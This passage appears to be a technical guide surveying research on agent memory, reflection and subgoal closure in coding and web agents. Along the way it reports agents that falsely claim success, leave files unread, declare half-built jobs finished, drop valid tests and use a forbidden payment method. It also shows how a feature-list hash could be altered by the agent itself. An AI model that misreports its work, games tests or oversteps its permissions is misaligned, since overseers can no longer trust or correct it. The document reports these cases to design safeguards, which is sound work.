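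Failed attempts take up space in the context, and at some point the agent no longer needs them. In *When to Forget*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured when that happens. They ran agents on planning problems, such as choosing courses or scheduling workers, and stopped each run after some failures. They then continued the run in three ways: with the record of the failures intact, with a short summary in its place, and with the record deleted. The environment and random seeds were the same, so differences in success and token use came from the change to the record and from what followed.

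In one case, Qwen3-8B had tried six courses for a timetable slot, and all had failed. The researchers compared the three treatments at seven points in the run, five times each.

| Point in the run | Full record | Summary | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 15 | 5 of 5 succeed | 0 of 5 succeed | 0 of 5 succeed |
| Steps 17 to 25 | all succeed | all succeed, at a higher cost | all succeed |
| Step 27 | all succeed, 23,754 tokens | all succeed, 21,846 tokens | all succeed, about 82,000 tokens |

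The agent had the same record or the same summary at every point, so only the state of the task can explain why the summary did very badly at step 15 but slightly better than the full record at step 27. The summary listed all six courses as having been invalid when the agent tried them, but left out the tool's responses, which can include the reason for a failure. The agent may have done worse because it lacked those reasons, though the experiment doesn't test this. The experiment also covers only one task, and the five runs with the full record used identical numbers of tokens, so they provide little more evidence than a single run.

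The larger comparison covers five models. Chen, Wei and colleagues also trained a selector, called RECAP, that uses the run so far to predict whether shortening or deleting a record would save tokens and whether it would reduce success. RECAP changes the record only if it predicts that the change will save tokens without reducing success. They accepted the selector's rule only if tests on separate tasks made them confident that it would do harm on at most 20% of tasks and fail to save tokens on at most 20%.

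| Model | Success, keeping everything | Success, always summarizing | Success, always deleting | Success with RECAP | Tokens saved by RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.3% | 81.5% | 73.0% | 94.7% | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5% | 80.8% | 90.1% | 94.6% | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 89.1% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 801 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.9% | 67.7% | 72.6% | 73.9% | 183 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 91.9% | 88.3% | 90.1% | 91.9% | 5,000 |

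The savings are averages over pairs of runs that both succeeded. Always summarizing lowered success for every model, and for four of the five it also used more tokens in those pairs, because the extra steps later used more tokens than the shorter record saved. RECAP avoided most of these losses but saved very few tokens. Even in its best case, Hunyuan-A13B, it cut average token use over all runs by only 2.1%. On Qwen3-14B, a simple rule based on the age of the record matched RECAP's success rate and saved slightly more.

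The tasks probably favor keeping the record, because the researchers included only runs in which the agent failed at least twice and then succeeded with its full history. They also changed the record once per run, whereas a real scaffold would do so repeatedly, and they edited raw transcripts instead of a decision log. Still, the results suggest that a sensible default is to keep a failed attempt in full while the agent works on the subgoal it belongs to, then reduce it to a line in the context and keep the details in the log.

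### Why no test isolates the decision log

No published experiment appears to isolate a decision log from an agent's other memory. *Remember When It Matters* removes a whole memory store, and *Beyond Semantic Organization* removes the check on what enters one. Liu, Pei and colleagues came closest. They gave agents five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering problems with automatic scoring, and asked them to improve on a reference solution within eight hours and $50. One agent had the solution's code and a polished write-up, while the other had the same code and a record of decisions, dead ends and partial successes from earlier agents' attempts. The researchers removed every attempt that beat the reference so that neither agent could copy a better answer.

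With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the agent with the record made useful progress sooner than the agent without it on all five tasks. On one task, it chose a successful approach after 9 minutes, while the other agent took 395 minutes to find the same one. On another, the agent without the record tried a method at minute 19 that the record listed as a dead end. The method failed, and the agent tried it again at minute 350, having forgotten the first attempt.

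But the agent with the record finished ahead on only three tasks. On a fourth, which involved speeding up a calculation, it stuck with a design recommended in the record, and the other agent overtook it with an idea that wasn't there. On the fifth, it tried the alternatives in the record, but none beat a simple design that the other agent spent the whole time refining. With the older Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the record did better on both of these tasks. A log of past choices may therefore help a weaker model more, and hold back a model that could find something better without it. This interpretation is tentative because it rests on a handful of runs. The record also contained practical tips and result tables, so we can't tell from this study what the decisions and reasons contributed.

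A proper test would hold the model, task list and compression constant and vary only the log. One group of agents would have no log, another a list of decisions, a third the decisions with reasons and rejected options, and a fourth all of that plus conditions for reopening decisions. The researcher would add neutral text to the shorter versions so that all four were the same length. Each run would resume from a saved point where the agent is likely to reconsider an earlier choice, and only some runs would include new evidence against that choice. The researcher would then count needless switches in the runs without new evidence and missed switches in the runs with it. Some of the original choices should be wrong, because otherwise the test would favor any log that makes the agent keep its earlier choices. If two versions lead to different outcomes in 30% of cases, detecting a difference of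 15 percentage points takes about 105 cases of each kind, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

### Invented, guessed and outdated reasons

After compression removes the discussion behind a choice, a model can still write a plausible reason for it. Asked at step 80 why it chose `sqlite3` at step 30, the model might write that `sqlite3` was faster, though nobody compared speeds. A later agent can't distinguish this from a real reason, and may reject good evidence because of it. OpenAI's practice of updating the log after a chunk of work carries this risk if compression happens before the update. The agent should write the entry when it makes the choice, or at least before the next compression, and label any entry written after that as reconstructed.

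Even an entry written right after the decision can overstate the case for the chosen option if the other option was nearly as good, as in the repeated runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared. The accurate reason is then "either would work". This is worth recording because a later agent can see that switching would take several steps and gain almost nothing, but can still switch if the chosen option causes problems.

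Shortening a log can turn a guess into a stated fact. For example, "Nobody has confirmed that the program will stay on one server" becomes "the program runs on one server", and models readily build on such statements. The list of current decisions should therefore copy an entry's assumptions word for word or leave them out.

Other reasons were true when the agent wrote them but no longer are. Lopopolo's team first put all its guidance in one large file. The file filled up with outdated rules, and agents couldn't tell which ones still applied. The team replaced it with a short guide to separate documents, automatic checks on their structure and links, and an agent that regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code. A decision log allows a more targeted check because each fact is recorded with its source. When `deploy.yaml` changes, the scaffold can search for entries that cite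 it and mark them for review. In the library example, this would have flagged D-4 as soon as the user added the second server, even if the agent had never doubted its choice.

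## Writing lessons from failure into memory

A decision log records why an agent made a choice, but not why an attempt failed. Reflection memory stores the lessons the model writes about its failures. These lessons work best when the feedback identifies the defect and the agent can start over. With vaguer feedback, the model often writes a false diagnosis that misleads later attempts.

### Reflexion and its results in 2023

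Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced the best-known version, which has five steps.

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. It can be a set of tests, a hand-written rule, a comparison with the right answer or another model call.
3. If the attempt failed, a model reads the transcript and the verdict, then writes what went wrong and what to do next time.
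4. The scaffold stores this reflection, usually keeping only the latest one to three.
5. The task restarts, with the stored reflections in the agent's context.

In one ALFWorld household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from a desk that also held the lamp, then tried to use a lamp at another desk. In its reflection, the agent noted where the lamp was, and its next attempt succeeded.

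With Reflexion, the agent completed 130 of ALFWorld's 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without reflections. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, Reflexion scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. It brought no clear gain on WebShop, a simulated online store, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts.

Reflexion also reports results with parts of the method removed, on 50 hard exercises in the Rust programming language. GPT-4 solved 60% alone, 68% with tests and reflection, and 60% with tests but no reflection. With reflection but no tests it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when its code was correct and kept editing. Each eight-point difference is only four exercises, but later work supports the conclusion that reflection needs a good signal of whether the attempt succeeded.

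### Reflection against plain retries

An agent that retries a task may succeed simply because it has another chance. To control for this, *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents with and without reflections the same first attempt and up to five more.

| Model | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
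| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

The 16-point gain on WebShop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other WebShop differences are less certain, since each is based on 100 shopping goals.

In a separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini, Bai and colleagues varied how often the agent saw its stored reflections. On ALFWorld, an agent that always saw them reached 76.1% by the third attempt and then stopped improving. One that saw them three-quarters of the time reached 81.3% by the sixth, and one that never saw them reached 74.6%. On HotpotQA, the agent with reflections led by one or two points at first, but after five attempts the agent without them was ahead by 50% to 49%. That agent correctly answered 14 of the 64 questions it had initially failed, whereas Shinn and colleagues had found that plain retries on HotpotQA corrected none.

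A simple calculation shows how an early lead can disappear. Suppose a plain retry succeeds with probability 0.3. A correct lesson raises this to 0.6, a false one lowers it to 0.05, and the first lesson is correct with probability 0.6 and never changes. After n retries, the chance of success is

with the lesson: 1 − 0.6 × 0.4ⁿ − 0.4 × 0.95ⁿ

without it: 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

After one retry, the agent with a lesson has a success rate of 38%, compared with 30% for the agent without one. After three retries it is behind, at 62% to 66%, and after five it is further behind, at 68% to 83%. By then, correct lessons have already helped, but agents with false lessons are still stuck. Withholding the lesson on some attempts gives agents with false lessons a chance to try something else.

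Bai and colleagues built a more deliberate version called VEX². After each failure, a model lists several possible approaches and divides the remaining attempts among them, so that the attempts don't all depend on one diagnosis. VEX² beat plain retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, although the two gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

### Two diagnoses of one failed test

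Suppose the calendar agent reaches its step limit after two of the five edits in the save fix. An appointment at 9:00 in Helsinki now produces a reminder e-mail that gives the time as 7:00, so the e-mail test fails. The model could write either of these diagnoses:

```
Correct: Stored times are now universal, but the reminder code
         still treats them as local. Convert them there.
False:   Removing the conversion on saving was a mistake.
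         Put it back.
```

If the feedback is only "failed", both explanations are plausible. The exact times help, because a two-hour gap suggests a missing conversion, but they aren't enough to decide between the two. Rerunning the e-mail test doesn't decide it, because the test passes with either change. Running the full test suite does, because putting the conversion back makes the appointments late again.

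If the scaffold stores the false diagnosis, the agent will probably start its next attempt with the display fix. That fix would work if the agent finished it, but a half-finished display fix fails tests too. The agent could then write a second false lesson, and its memory would contain warnings against both correct solutions.

Agents are more likely to diagnose a failure correctly when the feedback identifies the defect. *DecompGym* (2026) tests agents on designing algorithms that break large optimization problems into smaller ones. After an audit had rejected an agent's method, the next attempt passed the audit in 42 of 44 cases with reflection and in 40 of 101 when the agent started again from the original task. Of the 59 reflection retries that failed, 43 had a different problem, which was that their result missed a target and the feedback gave no further detail. The reflecting agents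 also received their previous program, so reflection itself may explain only part of the difference.

A partly correct diagnosis of a failure may not help an agent avoid repeating it. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents avoided a past failure more often if they had noticed it, located the step and explained the cause correctly. Locating the step alone was associated with avoiding the failure less often.

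*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined 16 ALFWorld tasks on which GPT-3.5 had kept writing nearly the same reflection. None of the 121 reflections named the right object. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the scaffold restated the task at each restart.

When Dixit and colleagues erased the agent's memory, it solved two of the 16 tasks on its first attempt. With memory, those two had taken seven and eight attempts. Without memory, the agent did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts. But the original logs list ten of those 14 as solved in fewer than ten attempts, so the evidence that memory did harm is limited to two tasks.

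A program then extracted the failed actions from the transcript, so the model no longer had to work out what had gone wrong. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from zero to 86%, but the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time and solved two tasks. Correcting a false belief with better feedback doesn't give the model an ability it lacks.

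### Reflection within one attempt

A restart removes the damage the failed attempt did. Within a single attempt, half-finished edits, deleted files and sent e-mails remain, so the agent has to repair the current state and change its approach. It also has to recognize the failure before anyone has judged the finished work.

*My FAULT* (2026) describes an agent that corrected a false belief by checking it. The agent had to heat a tomato and put it on a side table. Three attempts at heating did nothing, but the agent later assumed that the tomato was hot. It corrected this belief only when it examined the tomato and found it cold. It then heated the tomato and finished in 19 steps, compared with eight in a run without these errors.

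The agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) reflects more often. An evaluator scores the run after every action, and a score of zero triggers a new written plan. The scaffold keeps the latest three plans. This works well for actions with a visible result, such as switching on a light. It would work badly for the save fix, where tests fail after the first two edits even though those edits are correct.

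Some tasks do give agents reliable feedback as they work. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) uses grid puzzles that come with solved examples, so an agent can run its program on the examples and see exactly where the program fails. If it does very badly, the agent can start a new search for patterns, with a summary of the failure.

Reconsidering without new evidence is much less useful. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a web agent recheck its work several times. When the agent had no memory, its success rate stayed between 37.4% and 40.6%, compared with 39.0% before any rechecking. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports that models repeated the same category of error in 85% of 567 reflection attempts on open-ended tasks, although reflection did raise the average pass rate. These results fit those of DeLoop,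 in which prompting stuck agents to criticize their own work had little effect.

### Lessons for other tasks

Newer systems carry lessons from one task to the next. In ReasoningBank, a model judges whether each finished run succeeded or failed and writes up to three lessons from it. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. For a new task, the scaffold finds the most similar earlier task and adds its lessons to the prompt. The agent must state at each step whether it will use them.

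In one test, an agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it looked only at the page of recent orders and gave the wrong date. With a lesson from an earlier task, it opened the full order history.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, ReasoningBank raised three models' success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Verified, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 54.0% to 57.4%. To measure how much failures contributed, Ouyang and colleagues tested an agent with different memories on 187 shopping tasks. The agent solved 39.0% with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Lessons from successes thus added about 14 solved tasks, and including failures added about six more.

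*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACE that keeps its lessons in a list. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. One model call extracts lessons from a run and another turns them into small additions, which ordinary code merges into the list. On AppWorld's simulated applications, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4 to 57.2. It did this without access to correct answers, using signals such as whether code ran.

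On AppWorld's standard test set, the same agent scored 53.3 without ACE, 56.9 when ACE updated its lessons without using small additions, and 70.3 when it used them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also report that in an older system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, a single full rewrite shrank the memory from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

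### How flawed lessons spread

Agents tend to copy what they retrieve from memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too, including any errors. The researchers tested three agents built on GPT-4o-mini: one that answered questions about health records, one that predicted a car's path and one that classified network attacks.

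| Runs added to the memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, initial examples only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

To confirm that errors were spreading, Xiong and colleagues ran a version of the driving agent that retrieved the same records, but with correct outputs in place of the stored ones. Agents that had stored everything, or everything a model approved, fell further behind this version as they handled more tasks. The agent that selected records most strictly caught up with it.

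A memory can also get worse when every experience it draws on is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had a model write lessons from the correct solutions. GPT-5.4 still solved all 19 with lessons written in a single pass, but its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round when the model updated the lessons after each puzzle.

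They then varied what the model could do at each update and measured accuracy after 400 steps.

| How the memory changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewriting existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Adding lessons, with old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adding and deleting, without editing | 64.0% |
| Adding lessons, with old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeping the raw records, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting did harm, and so did showing the model its earlier lessons, probably because the model built on the mistakes in them. Newer agents that managed their own memory also improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still a net gain.

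A bad lesson can put an agent in a loop. In one WebShop memory, a stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and deleting that workflow raised the success rate.

Raw records don't always work better than lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 48.8% of WebArena tasks using ReasoningBank's lessons and 42.1% using a memory of raw runs. The two studies used different tasks, and Ouyang and colleagues retrieved one experience at a time, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues put the whole memory in the context. Whichever form works better, the scaffold should keep the original runs, as it keeps old entries in a decision log.

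### Triggers, checks, retrieval and expiry

A model should normally reflect only after something other than itself has identified a failure. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) prompts for a reflection only when an external verifier rejects the answer. A model that reflects on every answer may replace a correct one with a wrong one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that, on HotpotQA questions of medium difficulty, reflection often did harm when at least half of the model's sampled answers were already right. For the calendar agent, a sensible trigger for reflection is a failure that remains after all five edits.

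A failed test shows that something is wrong, but the lesson an agent draws from it also needs checking. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that isn't allowed to pay for reservation changes with travel certificates. It tries anyway, the payment fails, and it stores advice to do the steps in a different order. The proposed safeguard is to have a separate model write the lesson and to store it only if all reviewers agree. Where tests exist, applying the lesson and running the full suite gives better evidence than another model's opinion.

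How strict the check must be depends on how the agent uses its memory. ReasoningBank's judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but success rates were similar with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate. A lenient judge hurt performance in experiments by Xiong and colleagues. Their agents used whole stored solutions as examples, which agents probably copy more closely than optional advice. Some bad advice also had little effect on ACE's score. On a financial labeling task, the score was 70.7% without ACE and 78.3% with it. The score with ACE fell to 76.1% when one update in five was deliberately harmful, and to 66.7% when every update was.

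Retrieving more lessons can lower an agent's success rate. ReasoningBank's success rate on shopping tasks was 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task and fell steadily to 44.4% with lessons from four. Each lesson should also have a scope. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate lists for a narrow group of tasks, a wider family and all tasks, and calls for evidence from several groups of tasks before a lesson is applied to all of them. For example, "convert stored times in the reminder code" applies to only one program, while "run the full test suite after restoring old code" could apply to many.

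The simplest expiry rule is Reflexion's limit of three, which discards good lessons as readily as bad ones. ReasoningBank never deletes anything. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule based on results, which deletes a record if

retrievals > n and average score of the runs that used it ≤ β,

where the builder chooses n and β. With scores based on correct answers, this raised success on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%, with smaller gains for the other two agents. With scores from a model, it lowered success on the same task from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the model misjudged useful records. A builder without reliable scores can instead have the scaffold flag a lesson for review when the relevant file changes, as with entries in a decision log.

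### Why reflection rarely prevents a reversal

Reflection memory suits tasks where the same failure recurs, it is clear whether an attempt failed, and the agent can start over. For example, an agent might miss older orders that a page hides, call a tool without knowing that it needs its arguments in an unusual format, or run a nightly job that fails the same way each time. One correct lesson can save effort on many later runs.

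A reversal within a run has few of these features. The calendar agent restores the old conversion because it mistakes an unfinished fix for a wrong one. If it reflects at that moment, it will probably record the same misreading, and the stored lesson will make the error harder to correct. Even an accurate lesson usually comes after the edits are lost, and the agent still has to restore them.

To avoid the reversal, the agent needs a reminder of its three missing edits before it acts. A task list can provide that reminder, and a closing rule can protect a fix that is already finished. Reflection can help afterward if the agent makes the same kind of reversal in several runs and a person or a test confirms the cause. The lesson can then become a standing instruction for the next run, such as "finish all planned edits before judging a fix by its tests".

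## Closing finished subgoals and allowing justified reopening

If an agent closes a subgoal that contains a mistake, a rule against reopening it keeps the agent from fixing the mistake, and later subgoals then build on that mistake. Developers therefore need to define what evidence is enough to close a subgoal and which events justify reopening it.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how well agents perform when nobody checks their work. They gave ten agents series of 20 coding requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects, and ran hidden tests after each request without showing the agents the results. The agents completed 95% of requests on average when each was given on its own, but only 51% of the series ended with every hidden test passing. Agents failed a request about twice as often when it built on code that contained an earlier mistake.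 This was partly because those requests were harder, but agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' own code.

### Who decides that a subgoal is finished

The easiest standard to apply for closing a subgoal is the model's own statement that it is finished, but that statement is often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and most of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that customer-service agents claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. The gap is large, though the telecom tasks may differ in other ways too.

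How much a passing test proves depends on who wrote it. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents closed a request once their own tests passed, and that those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Tests that a model derives from existing code can even protect a bug. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests for faulty changes, the tests locked in between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, so that fixing one would make a test fail. In the original calendar bug, such a test might require a 9:00 appointment to appear at 11:00. A closing test should therefore be based on the requirement, and the scaffold should confirm that it fails before the work and passes afterward.

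A second model is poor at judging whether code is correct. Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time. Lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. At the best accuracy in this test, a strict reviewer that rejected half of the correct subgoals would also reject about 65% of the wrong ones. If 5 subgoals in 100 were wrong, it would send back 51, and only three of those would need more work.

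Anthropic reports better results from its grader for developers (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). The grader compares the work with a rubric that the developer writes, and the agent revises whatever falls short. This raised task success by up to 10 points in Anthropic's tests. The two findings are compatible, because a reviewer can prompt useful improvements without being accurate enough to decide when a subgoal should close.

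A person can notice that the requirement itself was wrong, which a test based on that requirement can't reveal. The person doesn't have to diagnose the fault. Cuadron and Gupta used the hidden tests in place of a person, sending agents a bare "verification failed" message after each failed request and allowing one repair. The share of completed series rose from 51% to 59%. With two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Wrongly rejecting one correct request in ten lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them lost most of the benefit. People's time is best spent on subgoals that take a lot of work to undo, such as the design of a database.

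### Anthropic's protected feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes agents that looked at a half-built application, saw that earlier sessions had made progress, and declared the job done. To prevent this, Anthropic had the first session write a list of everything the application should do. The list for a copy of the claude.ai website had over 200 features, each with a description, steps for testing it, and a `"passes"` field set to `false`.

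AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), based on a talk by two Anthropic employees, describes what each later session does.

1. It reads a progress file.
2. It starts the application and runs a quick test.
3. It picks one feature that doesn't pass.
4. It builds the feature and tries it in a browser.
5. If the feature works, it saves the code in a commit, a permanent snapshot, and changes the feature's field to true.
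6. If features remain, a new session starts with an empty context.

According to the summary of the design in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, the agent may edit only the `passes` field. If the agent obeys, it can't finish early by deleting or weakening a feature. Anthropic chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text, but the format doesn't prevent edits. For tests, Anthropic recommends a similar instruction, that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". Without such an instruction, models do discard valid tests. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), models that regenerated tests after a program's behavior changed dropped 8.8 valid tests on average and added 9.7.

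Bernstein, a tool for running coding agents, enforces the rule in code. It stores a hash of the feature list and won't load the list if the hash no longer matches. It also runs each feature's check itself and sets `passes` from the result. The hash is in the same file as the list, so an agent could in principle change both. A builder can prevent this by keeping a second copy of the hash where the agent can't change it.

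In the first version of Anthropic's design, built with Claude Opus 4.5, a second agent, the evaluator, agreed with the builder on what "done" meant before any coding began. One stage of a game-making program had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program and sent the work back if it scored below the threshold on any criterion. Early versions of the evaluator found real problems but approved the work anyway, and fixing this took several rounds of changes to its prompt. The full system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but only its game responded to the keyboard. Anthropic later revised the design for stronger models.

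With Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the separate stages and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. In a music program that took four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator still found that the record button didn't record. Anthropic gave up long feature lists partly because an early list could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* similarly advises replacing some fixed rules with the model's judgment. But the model's judgment shouldn't decide whether work is finished, since even Claude Opus 5.5, the best model Cuadron and Gupta tested, left a third of the series incomplete. Checking only at the end is reasonable for a short build, but in a long one the agent may have built several features on a mistake before the check.

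### Regression tests as gates

A regression is a change that makes a previously passing test fail. In the BOBA experiments, 23% to 43% of series contained at least one regression, depending on the model, and the agent had usually broken its own work on an earlier request. Agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models maintain software over up to 20 rounds of changes. Most models avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of their tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half.

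A gate blocks a change from being saved while it breaks an older test. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes adding one when 16 agents kept breaking finished features as they built new ones. The gate blocked such changes but didn't make the model better at writing them. Near the limits of Opus 4.6's ability, new features and fixes still frequently broke old ones. Gates are also useful after repairs, because the "verification failed" messages in the BOBA experiments raised the share of series with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points.

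Running every test after every edit can be slow. Carlini had each agent run a different fixed sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. A scaffold can also select the tests that a change is most likely to affect. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gave a small model a map of which tests depend on which files, along with instructions to write tests first. On 100 bug reports, the share of previously passing tests that the model's patches broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. With the same instructions but no map, the share rose to 9.94%.

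With the map, the agent broke 407 fewer tests, but two bug reports account for 390 of those, and the agent produced no patch for one of them. The share of patches that broke at least one test didn't fall (30% without the map, 33% with it). A map is still a sensible way to choose tests for frequent runs, as long as the scaffold runs the full suite before it closes a subgoal.

### Five states and the events between them

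Ordinary task lists move a subgoal straight from "in progress" to "completed". A closing rule needs two more states. "Checked" means that the subgoal passes its own test, though the work may have broken something else. "Reopened" means there is reason to doubt a closed subgoal, which may still turn out to be fine.

| From | To | Event that permits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Open | In progress | The agent selects the subgoal, and everything it depends on is closed |
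| In progress | Checked | The scaffold runs the subgoal's test, and it passes |
| Checked | Closed | The full test suite passes, a person approves if the subgoal requires it, and the scaffold saves a commit |
| Checked | In progress | Another test fails, or the person finds a defect |
| Closed | Reopened | The subgoal's test fails, its requirement changes, something it depends on changes, or the user asks |
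| Reopened | Closed | The test still fits the requirement and passes on the current code |
| Reopened | In progress | The test fails, or the new requirement needs a new test |

The agent selects subgoals, and the scaffold makes every other change. The agent can't edit a reopened subgoal until a test has failed or the requirement has changed, so a false alarm usually takes one test run. A new preference doesn't justify reopening a subgoal, so the save fix stays closed even if the calendar agent later finds the display fix more elegant.

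### Three rules for reopening

Under strict closure, only a person can reopen a subgoal. This keeps the agent from reopening subgoals needlessly, but it also locks in any mistake the closing test missed if nobody is available to reopen the subgoal.

Under the second rule, the agent can reopen a subgoal if it meets a requirement. The best requirement is to give evidence, such as a new failing test or a changed fact with its source, and to list the other subgoals that the change will affect. Such evidence is easy to produce only when the reason is real. A fixed limit, such as two reopenings per task, discourages justified and unjustified reopenings equally, so it works better as a backstop.

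Under the third rule, the scaffold reopens a closed subgoal when one of its dependencies changes, much as it can flag a decision-log entry when a cited file changes. How well this works depends on how well the dependencies are recorded, and the builder has to decide which changes should reopen a subgoal.

### Which changes should count

Nobody appears to have compared these rules directly, but Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied a similar choice in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. Their commit guards are checks that run just before an agent's action takes effect ("commit" is used in the database sense of making a change permanent). In one case, an agent reads that a dataset has passed validation and decides to publish it, but someone else changes the record before the agent acts. Publishing is still safe if the change only updates an audit field, but not if the validation result is now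 "failed".

Zheng and colleagues tested 16 such infrastructure operations in a simulator and in a PostgreSQL database. Without a guard, 45.5% of the scripted actions in the database were unsafe. They compared three guards. The first blocks an action if anything in the system has changed, the second if the version of the record has changed, and the third if the conditions for the action no longer hold.

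| What the guard compares | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe actions allowed, anticipated hazards | Unanticipated hazards missed, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 100% | 0 | 2 |
| The record's version | 80% | 0 | 2 |
| The action's conditions | 0% | 0 | 5 |

The 80% reflects the mix of cases in the test. The version guard blocked an action after every harmless change to the record itself, but never after a harmless change elsewhere. The guard that checked conditions avoided all these false blocks, but it missed every hazard that its conditions didn't cover, such as a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete.

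False alarms do less harm for closed subgoals than in this study, because a lapse triggers a test instead of stopping an action. Comparing versions is therefore a good default when the tests are quick, but listing exact conditions is worth the effort when each recheck takes hours or needs a person. In either case, the scaffold should record the version, not the model. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the model's version number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions, because the models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had seen.

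### Explaining a refusal

Zheng and colleagues also tested what agents do after an action is blocked. They used four small open models and 1,839 blocked actions, all unsafe to retry.

| What the agent received | Tried again |
|---|---|
| Notice that the version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The same notice, with the current data | 26.6% |
| Notice that a condition had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
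| The condition that had failed and the value observed | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from supplying current data and stating that a condition had failed. Naming the failed condition reduced retries by another 3.6 points, below the five-point threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful difference. Retry rates also varied widely between models. With the first notice, Llama-3.2-3B retried in 96.5% of cases and Phi-4-mini in 21.8%. Since every retry in this test was a mistake, the results don't show whether a detailed notice would also discourage justified retries.

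When an agent asks to reopen a finished subgoal, a refusal that gives the reasons and the evidence needed to reopen it is better than "This subgoal is closed." For example, the refusal could read, "The save fix was closed with all tests passing. They still pass on the current code, and the requirement hasn't changed. A failing test would reopen it."

### A closed database table and a new requirement

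Suppose the calendar program now keeps its appointments in PostgreSQL, and the agent has closed the subgoal of designing the table:

```
item:        4, create the appointments table
status:      closed at code version 3d91b7
check:       storage tests, all passed
relies_on:   schema.sql
             R-2: each appointment happens once
used_by:     5 day view, 6 reminder e-mails, 7 export
```

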